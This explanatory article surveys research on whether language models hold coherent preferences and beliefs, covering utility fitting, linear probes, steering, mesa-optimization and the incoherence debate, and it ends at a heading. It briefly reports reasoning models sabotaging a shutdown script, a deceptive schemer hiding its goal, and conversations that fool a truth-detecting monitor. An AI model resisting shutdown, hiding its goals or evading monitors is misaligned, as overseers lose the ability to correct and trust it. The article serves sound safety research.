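# Internal representations and behavior as evidence of coherence in language models

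## What coherence means inside a model and in its behavior

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make choices as they produce text. They take one task over another, rank policies and state values. Researchers disagree about whether these choices reflect consistent preferences. Some judge by what models do and say, while others examine the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, because they think a pattern there may stay stable even when the answers vary.

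A made-up case shows how the two kinds of evidence can conflict. A tester asks a model to choose between translating a contract and writing a poem about autumn. It picks the contract, but when the tester reverses the order of the options, it picks the poem. It contradicts itself often across several hundred such pairs. A researcher then applies a simple formula to the model's internal representations and gets a single ranking of all the tasks that barely changes when the prompts are reworded. The model may have a settled preference that it expresses badly, or the formula may be measuring something other than preference, such as how technical a task is.

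### Coherence in behavior

Behavioral coherence is the degree to which a model's choices and answers fit one stable set of preferences or beliefs across wordings, orders and situations. The strictest version comes from decision theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call preferences coherent when they are complete (for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A utility function can represent such preferences by giving each outcome a number, with the preferred outcome always getting the higher one. Models sometimes break these rules, so researchers estimate the numbers that best reproduce their choices, called fitted utilities.

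A good fit may be weak evidence of coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that philosophers often regard representations of this kind as easy to obtain. They add a further requirement that if a model picks A over B, it should also pick an improved A over B, except in unusual cases.

A bad fit is also ambiguous. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) counts two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both, and it gives two reasons why a coherent agent might still give conflicting answers. One is that the question has several reasonable readings. In one experiment the paper discusses, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down mid-task, which looks like self-preservation. Later researchers found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made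 clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The other is indifference. A model with no preference between saving people of two nationalities must still name one if the tester insists. When another team added a neutral option to such comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it every time.

The contradiction over the contract and the poem could easily come from indifference. If the model has no preference between them, the order of the options may be enough to change its answer, and the contradiction is only weak evidence about whether it has stable preferences elsewhere. The contradictions Graham and colleagues look for are harder to explain this way. They asked a version of GPT-4.1, retrained on insecure code, to describe itself 20 times, and it gave five incompatible identities. The original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

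### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The model dissected in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Both add to it:

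x(after the layer) = x(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. Later work takes this view of the model from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The numbers in the residual stream at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

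To find out what the activations encode, researchers often use a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. A probe is a weighted sum:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researcher collects activations for many examples with known labels, such as true and false sentences, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. For example, with two activations instead of 4,096, if w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, then activations of (3, 1) score 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, and activations of (1, 2) score 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5.

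A probe's weights also define a direction in activation space along which its score rises. Researchers interpret such directions as representing concepts, traits or preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict a model's fitted utilities and call its weight vector, w, the preference vector.

In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model runs and watches what the model does. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that this can work because each layer adds to a running total, so an addition at one layer carries forward to every later layer. In the two-number example, adding w once to the activations raises the probe's score by 5, whatever the activations were. Because that rise follows from arithmetic alone, only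 a change in behavior is informative.

A model's activations can show a contradiction that its answers barely reflect. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), which studied stories rather than preferences, found that probes on models' activations could detect when a story contradicted itself. But when asked to rate the same stories for coherence on a seven-point scale, four of the six models gave coherent and incoherent stories average ratings less than one point apart. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they worked only when the sentence causing the contradiction was identified in advance, and the models had to find it themselves.

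### Four tests of representational coherence

Representational coherence is the degree to which a model's activations encode a preference, value or trait in the same way across topics and contexts, in a form that affects the model's behavior. A stable ranking from a probe is not enough to establish this. A probe's weights are fixed after fitting, so any stable feature of the text, such as the length of a task, will produce a stable ranking. Fitting a probe to thousands of choices also averages out their noise, which alone can make the ranking look more consistent than the choices themselves.

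Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set stricter standards for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A belief-like representation should be accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output, and they treat all four criteria as matters of degree. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues look for three properties in a value read along a direction in the model's activations: it predicts preferences across tasks and contexts, it changes when the model's evaluation changes, and steering along the direction changes the model's choices.

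The transfer test checks whether one direction predicts across topics. Gilg and colleagues sort their tasks into 14 topics, fit the probe on 13 and test it on the one left out, then repeat this for each topic. An earlier failure of truth probes shows why such a test is needed. Another team had built probes to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true, and these scored over 80% on common facts, but none of the sentences in that team's data contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

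Even a probe that transfers may be detecting only the content of the text. Gilg and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a separate text encoder, which represents the content of a task but plays no part in the choice. If this probe predicts as well as the one trained on the model's own activations, the content of the task is enough to explain the result.

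To pass the context test, a direction must keep its meaning from one situation to another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Before the questions, they then added a short exchange in which the user declared it opposite day and asked for reversed answers. The separation weakened after the first turn and reversed over the next few, so false answers scored as factual. A monitor that relied on the direction to flag falsehoods would have missed them. Herrmann and Levinstein would call this a different code, because they count a direction that flips with the subject matter as a failure of uniformity, even when the model stores the information along the same line.

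The evaluation test checks whether the reading changes when the model's evaluation changes. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favorable a thing is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like. Ice cream is equally cold for everyone, for example, but how good it is depends on who is eating it. To separate evaluation from description, they add an instruction such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, leave a task about cheese unchanged, and check whether the probe's score for that task rises along with the model's tendency to choose it.

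These last two tests are compatible, even though one requires constancy and the other requires change. A thermometer's reading changes throughout the day, but a given reading always means the same temperature. A flipped score alone could reflect either a changed evaluation or a changed meaning. If harmful tasks suddenly score higher than harmless ones, the researcher has to check separately whether the model now chooses them. If it does, the direction has kept its meaning and the evaluation has shifted. The opposite-day result is ambiguous for this reason. The direction failed as a representation of truth, but it may have kept its meaning if it represents whatever answer the conversation calls for, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected. They refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, and role-play conversations could still reverse it on the questions those conversations touched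 on.

In the intervention test, researchers alter the direction and check whether behavior changes. They can do this by steering or by patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B by adding their preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other, and the model switched its choice accordingly. A random direction of matched size had no effect. On a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices about as well, but steering did not shift them to a comparable degree.

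A null result like that one is hard to interpret, because a better intervention might have changed the model's behavior. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the readings at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and behavior stayed the same. Steering across a range of layers did change the output. A positive result is also limited, because it shows only that the direction can change a choice, not how much it contributes without steering.

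Even if the probe in the case of the contract and the poem passed all four tests, the model's answers would still flip with the order of the options. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model's outputs depend on other things besides its beliefs, and the same applies to its evaluations. A steady evaluation and a bias toward the first option can both affect one choice, in which case the probe and the answers are each accurate evidence about a different part of the process. If the bias were strong enough, the steady evaluation would hardly affect the model's choices.

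### Two meanings of "internal coherence"

Several papers use "internal" to describe how well a model's preferences fit together, a sense that is unrelated to activations and ordinary in economics and philosophy. Mazeika and colleagues say in their abstract that they study "the internal coherence of AI preferences", and they mostly measure whether a model's answers to forced choices between two options agree with one another. Ajayi and colleagues, who dispute the result, describe the same finding as preferences that are "internally consistent". Mazeika and colleagues also fit probes to activations in a separate, much shorter part of the paper, and only that part bears on representational coherence.

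The word "coherence" is also ambiguous. Graham and colleagues note that much of the literature uses it to describe whether a single response is intelligible. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error on a task into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total error, and find that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. Mazeika and colleagues find that coherence increases with scale. Both results could be true of the same model, because the first concerns the makeup of its errors and the second concerns how well its preferences fit together.

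### Inner misalignment

The safety question behind much of this work is whether a trained system could end up pursuing a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, a problem called inner misalignment. The standard account is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, not on the results it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search for a design that works was done by the person who designed it.

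Training a neural network is a search through possible networks for one that scores well on the training objective. This search may sometimes find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training, not one that anyone wrote down.

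A system's behavioral objective, by contrast, is the objective its behavior appears to optimize. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed actions, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, to behave like a bottle cap, so having one proves little.

Their maze example shows how the two can differ. An agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and during training every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so an observer couldn't determine from the agent's training behavior which goal it had learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned the first goal would go to a door, while one that learned the second would go just as competently to a red object. To find out which goal the agent had learned before it encountered such a maze,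 an observer would have to build one as a test or look inside the agent.

The worst scenarios require coherence, because a system that seizes power to pursue a wrong goal has to keep that goal over a long series of actions. Hägele and colleagues argue that if errors are mostly variance, failures will look more like industrial accidents. The critique *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that a large share of variance isn't reassuring, since a model whose errors are tiny and almost all random would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue a goal. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that internal search comes with coherent objectives, though they said in a footnote that this assumption needed more work.

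## What a model's choices and answers show

In behavioral studies of coherence, researchers typically ask a model many related questions, then check whether one hidden quantity, such as a utility or a degree of belief, would account for all the answers. If it does, they can use it to predict answers the model hasn't given yet, but this doesn't show what produces the answers.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

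Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models, all released by the end of 2024, two outcomes labeled A and B and asked which state of the world it would prefer, telling it to reply with only the letter. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the share of replies favoring an outcome to estimate how likely the model was to choose it. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they asked about only 8,965, choosing them in rounds and favoring pairs with similar estimated utilities and outcomes they had compared least.

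The next step turns these percentages into utilities. The team used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². Each time the model compares two outcomes, it is as if it drew one value from each curve and chose the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

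where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Equal means give Φ(0), or 50%. A wide gap between the means pushes the probability toward 100%, and large variances pull it back toward 50%. A computer adjusts the 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The team tested the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the favored outcome 92.0% of the time. On a simulated chooser that answered at random, the same procedure was 50.3% accurate. So the procedure doesn't produce a predictive ranking from random answers, which is a reasonable worry about a fitted model with 1,000 parameters. The random chooser's average confidence was still 58.7%, compared with 90.3% for GPT-4o, because 20 random answers seldom split exactly ten and ten.

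Utility models fit the choices of more capable language models better. Mazeika and colleagues use accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, as a stand-in for capability, and find that it has a correlation of about 0.76 with utility-model accuracy. More capable models also answer more consistently when a question is repeated or its options are reordered (a correlation of 0.87), and they produce fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The paper's text puts the cycle rate below 1% for the largest models, though its figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%.

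The team also ran two tests that go beyond ranking outcomes. In the first, models compared gambles, such as one with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximizer values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and larger models came closer to doing this. Better arithmetic could explain part of the trend, but the trend also appeared, somewhat more weakly, when the prompt named an uncertain event, such as an election, without giving its odds. In the second test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the preferences they showed in forced choices carry over to free answers, but far from perfectly.

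An accuracy of 92% rules out random choice but not a shallow rule. A model that favored whichever sentence sounded like better news would always rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, and a utility function would fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grow more alike with scale, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. That would be as consistent with models learning what people generally prefer as with models having values of their own. They also concede that each model compares outcomes against its own unstated picture of the present. If that picture already included a cure for cancer, the model would place little value on news of a cure. Moral constraints, such as a flat refusal to kill, fit badly on any numerical scale.

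### What averaging over order does

Models sometimes answer A whichever outcome comes first. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, though it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both at $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered B in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models give the same letter in both orders to express indifference when the prompt allows no neutral reply. Averaging over the two orders records such a pair as 50–50, which improved the utility model's fit across a wide range of language models.

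The model stops answering A in both orders once the dollar amount changes enough, but this doesn't establish that it was indifferent at $3,000. A model that mildly preferred the car but had a stronger bias toward A would also have answered A both times. Averaging would make that model look indifferent too, and would improve the fit for the same reason, because the bias cancels out. The safest reading is that any preference at $3,000 was weaker than the position bias. The averaged figure also doesn't describe a choice that any user sees. In actual use the options come in one order, and for pairs like this one the order determines the answer.

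### A stable ranking behind inconsistent answers

Averaging matters for cycles as well, because noise alone can produce them. Take three outcomes x, y and z with mean utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and give each a variance of 0.5. The denominator in the formula is then √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so only the gaps between the means count:

P(x over y) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.73

P(y over z) = Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.66

P(x over z) = Φ(1.0) ≈ 0.84

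The true ranking is always x, then y, then z. If we ask each question once, with fresh draws every time, the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x about 7.5% of the time. It makes the three opposite choices about 8.0% of the time. Its choices therefore form a cycle about 15.5% of the time, compared with 25% if each answer were a coin flip. All three answers match the true ranking only 40% of the time.

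An observer who saw one answer per pair would find this chooser more than halfway to random. If the observer asked each question 20 times and took the majority answer, fewer than one such triad in a thousand would contain a cycle. Both descriptions are accurate, because repeated answers reveal the chooser's ranking and single answers show how weakly that ranking determines any one choice.

The example depends on the chooser drawing values independently for each question. If it drew one value for each outcome and kept those values for all three questions, it could never produce a cycle. So for a real model, it matters how much of the noise is redrawn for each answer and how much stays fixed within a conversation.

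### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this for beliefs instead of preferences. They asked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief in a fact, could predict its answers to many different prompts about that fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judges from survey data whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judges whether a given player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

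The researchers collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were reports of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from very unlikely to very likely. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One came with no further instruction, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three framings each. For example, a problem could be framed as an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, or a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. These framings are equivalent for anyone who maximizes expected value, because a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is 1/5 here.

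Their statistical model gives each case one hidden belief z between 0 and 1. The reported probability scatters around z. Each decision follows

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant α sets how high the belief has to be before the model says yes, and β sets how sharply the answer switches at that point. Since β must be positive, a higher belief can only make a yes more likely. This is a strict requirement, and it is what entitles them to call z a belief: with unrestricted formulas, one number could encode any behavior at all. They estimated the constants on one set of cases. On new cases they inferred z from the three likelihood reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

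Across nine models, the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. For the strongest, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of case pairs that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible formulas made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also held up when the researchers left a whole framing, a whole domain, or both out of the fitting. One plain request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together.

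Smolin and Wilder used the fitted constants to compute the belief at which each model switched from no to yes, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. Less capable models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision. Within each framing, though, their answers still rose and fell with z. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models hold degrees of belief but convert them into numbers and actions inconsistently. They add that the reluctance to bet could also be ordinary risk aversion.

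To find out where the noise comes from, they had two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case in writing before answering. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variance in the probabilities stated for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In the earlier example, this means that much of the draw happens during the reasoning and stays fixed for the answers that follow. A model's answers can therefore be consistent within one conversation but differ from those of a second copy that reasoned differently. One copy's answers still partly predicted the other's, so part of the belief comes from the model rather than the conversation.

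The study is good evidence that strong models act on consistent estimates of fact, but it provides almost no evidence about their values. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplies the threshold, the costs or the payoffs, so the results measure how well a model pursues the objective it is given. A model could score near the top with no settled aims of its own, or with settled but undesirable ones. Smolin and Wilder also limit their claim to single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

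### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied only the answer format, either reversing the order of the scale or asking for a number instead of words. Every model's answers shifted significantly. The average shift often exceeded 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the survey. Changing the answer format could therefore move a model's apparent opinions further than opinions typically differ between countries.

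They also tested preferences that models never state. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters so that each pair differed in cultural tone, such as individualist against collectivist, and the models judged the pairs as if they were hiring. The ratings changed when the prompt asked for reasons first, when the scale switched between four, five and six points, and when the assigned role changed from hiring manager to career coach. Ratings for some tones changed far more than for others. Asking for reasons had the largest effect on long-term versus short-term orientation (0.77) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

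This result may be compatible with the robustness checks of Mazeika and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues translated their prompts into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, renamed the options and placed the choice within software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. But they report correlations between whole sets of utilities, which stay high as long as the broad order survives, and outcomes as different as a coffee mug and a global disaster will keep their order under almost any wording. Khan and colleagues looked at questions on which reasonable people differ, where small changes to the prompt have a noticeable effect. A model may rank extreme outcomes consistently but have almost no stable ranking of those in between.

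Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge is to a finding about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted curves of the form U(N) = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country and used them to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues compared the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. When they added a midpoint, GPT-4o was neutral in every comparison, as described earlier. They infer that the ranking is an artifact of forcing a choice.

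That inference is stronger than the data allow. Developers train chatbots to say that all lives count equally, so a neutral answer might express indifference or might be the trained reply to a sensitive question. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny a ranking when asked outright. The two teams also scored the answers differently, one with fitted curves and the other with average ratings. The experiment does show that the exchange rates can be called the model's view only with the qualifier "when it has to choose". Neither team tested whether the forced ranking ever influences a decision, such as whom an assistant helps first.

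Models' value priorities also change when values conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared two profiles for each of ten models. The first came from a standard questionnaire built on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, in which the model rates how much it resembles a described person. The second came from dilemmas that set two of the values against each other, such as security against independence in a plan for mass surveillance. GPT-4o scored how strongly the responses expressed each value. Compared with the questionnaire, benevolence toward people close to oneself and respect for tradition had higher priority in the dilemmas for all ten models. Conformity had lower priority in nine models, and concern for all people and for nature had lower priority in eight.

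Ten models from several companies share this shift, so it is not noise, and Zhang and colleagues describe the values as structured but dependent on context. However, the two profiles differ in how they were measured as well as in what they measure. One rests on agreement with short descriptions, and the other on a judge's reading of long answers to scenarios that the researchers wrote. The scenarios may therefore account for some of the shift.

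When the prompt told a model to speak for one side of a dilemma, its profile moved toward that side. The expected order (supporter, then neutral, then opponent) held strictly in 93 of the 100 combinations of ten models and ten values. This is weak evidence of incoherence, because a lawyer with firm convictions can also argue either side. The main concern is that a value measured with one prompt may reflect the assigned role rather than the model's own values. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews this line of work and concludes that models express structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them. It also notes that most such studies weigh values of the same kind and stop after one reply. In the dangerous case, a model weighs a goal it was assigned against the harm it would do to protect that goal, possibly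 over many steps.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, whose incoherence measure is variance's share of the total error, use tasks that have a right answer. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and compute

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance is the scatter around that average.

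The simplest case is a program that has to pass one automated test. Suppose a model's code passes in 80% of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is 0.8, so bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error is their sum, 0.20. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, 0.16/0.20, or 80%. For a single test, this measure equals the pass rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 80% to 99%, its error-incoherence also rises from 80% to 99%, while a model that always fails scores 0.

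Hägele and colleagues tested frontier models of mid-2025, among them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Their firmest finding is that the longer a model reasons or acts, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into those above and below its median length. The longer attempts were more incoherent but had about the same average scores, so changes in the pass rate can't explain the result. However, questions open to long arguments may also have more answers that somebody could argue for, which could explain it.

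The findings on scale are mixed, and only the first of the three described here measures language models directly. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI systems, animals, people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

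The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes both the trend and its meaning. It notes that incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions in Google's Gemma 3 family. In its example, a model with tiny, mostly random errors (a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001) scores above 99.9% incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the measure's name had misled readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

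Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the paper's authors, defended its substance, replying that the model in the example would be much better to face. If its rare failures are nearly all variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ from run to run, which makes bad behavior harder to sustain. He made an exception for a model whose training directly rewarded a bad goal. He added that developers work to lower the total error and put little pressure on how it divides between bias and variance, so researchers have to measure the division.

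The reply is fair about the errors, since no single wrong goal explains failures that really are scattered. But a model's task scores could vary even if its goal doesn't. It could fail at random because the task is hard, just as a chess player who always wants to win blunders in different places. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised blog post that the method's main limit is its need for a known correct answer, which open-ended goals don't have. On the safety questions without answer options, they could measure only how much the responses varied, and this variation rose with the length of the reasoning.

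Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive schemer, a model that hides its own goal while appearing to cooperate, would show up as bias because it steers consistently toward an unwanted outcome. This holds only on tasks where the model acts on that goal. On a benchmark where cooperating serves that goal, it would answer correctly and add almost nothing to either bias or variance.

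## Probes that read a model's preferences from its activations

Every method so far relies on a model's outputs, so it would miss a different goal held by a model that gave good answers. Probes read the model's activations instead, but in this work they are trained on the model's own choices, so they could not learn to detect a goal that never affected those choices.

### The first utility probes

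Mazeika and colleagues ran a short probing experiment alongside their behavioral study. They gave a model one outcome at a time, such as "You receive a kayak", and recorded the activations. They then computed the mean and variance of each outcome's utility as two weighted sums of those activations, whereas the ordinary Thurstonian fit had treated the mean and variance as free parameters for each outcome. They fitted the weights to the same forced choices and checked how well the new utilities predicted what the model chose.

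Mazeika and colleagues report results for three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy was little better than chance for the smallest model, rose with size, and came close to that of the directly fitted utilities for the 70B model. In a second comparison, which also covered two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the error fell from early to later layers. They conclude that utility representations exist inside the larger models.

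Probe accuracy could rise with model size because larger models represent the meaning of any sentence better, which makes it easier for a probe to detect whatever makes a sentence sound like good news. Accuracy would then rise even if no model represented its own preferences. Training a probe on a separate text encoder would have tested this explanation, and steering would have tested whether the probe's direction affects choices. The team ran neither test. The probe's failure on the smallest model is also hard to interpret, because a utility function fits small models' choices poorly, so the probe's training data was noisy.

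The probe may also have been tested only on outcomes it had seen in training, because the team's usual test holds out pairs of outcomes, not whole outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers can match any 500 targets for 500 outcomes, provided that no outcome's activations are a linear combination of the others'. In that case, the probe could have matched the fitted utilities by memorizing a value for each outcome, whatever the activations encoded. Memorization can't explain all of the accuracy, since every layer has the same number of activations and the later layers still did better. But only a test on unseen outcomes would show how much it explains.

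### Why the ranking always comes out consistent

A probe gives each item a single score, so the ranking it produces always meets the two conditions for coherent preferences, completeness and transitivity. Any two scores can be compared, and if a contract scores above a poem and the poem above a quiz, the contract scores above the quiz. This is true of any probe, including one with random weights.

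Suppose a model picks the contract over the poem 90% of the time, the poem over the quiz 90% of the time, and the quiz over the contract 80% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, but the Thurstonian fit still has to place the three tasks on a single scale. With equal variances, scaled so that the formula's denominator is 1, the best fit places the contract about 0.08 above the poem and the poem about 0.08 above the quiz. It predicts that the contract will beat the quiz 57% of the time, though it loses 80% of the time. A probe trained on these utilities would learn the ranking but not the cycle. The cycle shows up only in the accuracy of the predicted choices, because no ranking of the three tasks can predict the favored option in more than two of the three pairs.

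The training labels also leave out much of the inconsistency that behavioral tests find, because averaging over both orders of the options cancels the model's position bias. The probe reads a prompt with only one task, so option order can't affect its output.

A probe could show more coherence than behavior only by predicting something about the model that the model's choices didn't already predict. So far, probes have predicted less than the choices have. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early forum report on the project that became Gilg and colleagues' paper, found that utilities fitted to Gemma-3-27B's choices predicted about 87% of its choices, while a probe trained on those utilities predicted 77%.

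### Controls against easy explanations

Testing on held-out topics and comparing with a text encoder both address the worry that a probe reads content. A third control, older than either, addresses memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs can score well just by learning a list of words. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. A model has no reason to encode these, so any accuracy on them comes from the probe. They defined

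selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its 97% accuracy would be weak evidence about what the activations encode. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers still prefer them.

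*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best possible solution to them is a lookup table. In a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in real language it can be either. But when a probe is fitted to utilities for a fixed list of outcomes, the concern is precisely that it could work as a lookup table. Assigning random utilities to the 500 outcomes in the Llama experiment would have shown how much a probe could achieve by lookup alone.

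The random-label control is less informative when the test items are new. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token, so a linear probe with unrestricted weights could fit any labels for 4,000 training tasks. But one task's random label carries no information about another's, so accuracy on unseen tasks would be at chance anyway. High selectivity, meaning much better accuracy on real labels than on random ones, can also come from a related property. If the model likes math, a probe that had learned only to recognize math problems would do much better on real utilities than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore overstates the case when it says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

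A better control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will help it when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a success above a failure, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. To test preference probes the same way, a researcher could shuffle utilities among tasks on the same topic. Any accuracy the control probe still had would come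 from topic alone.

### A probe result that shrank

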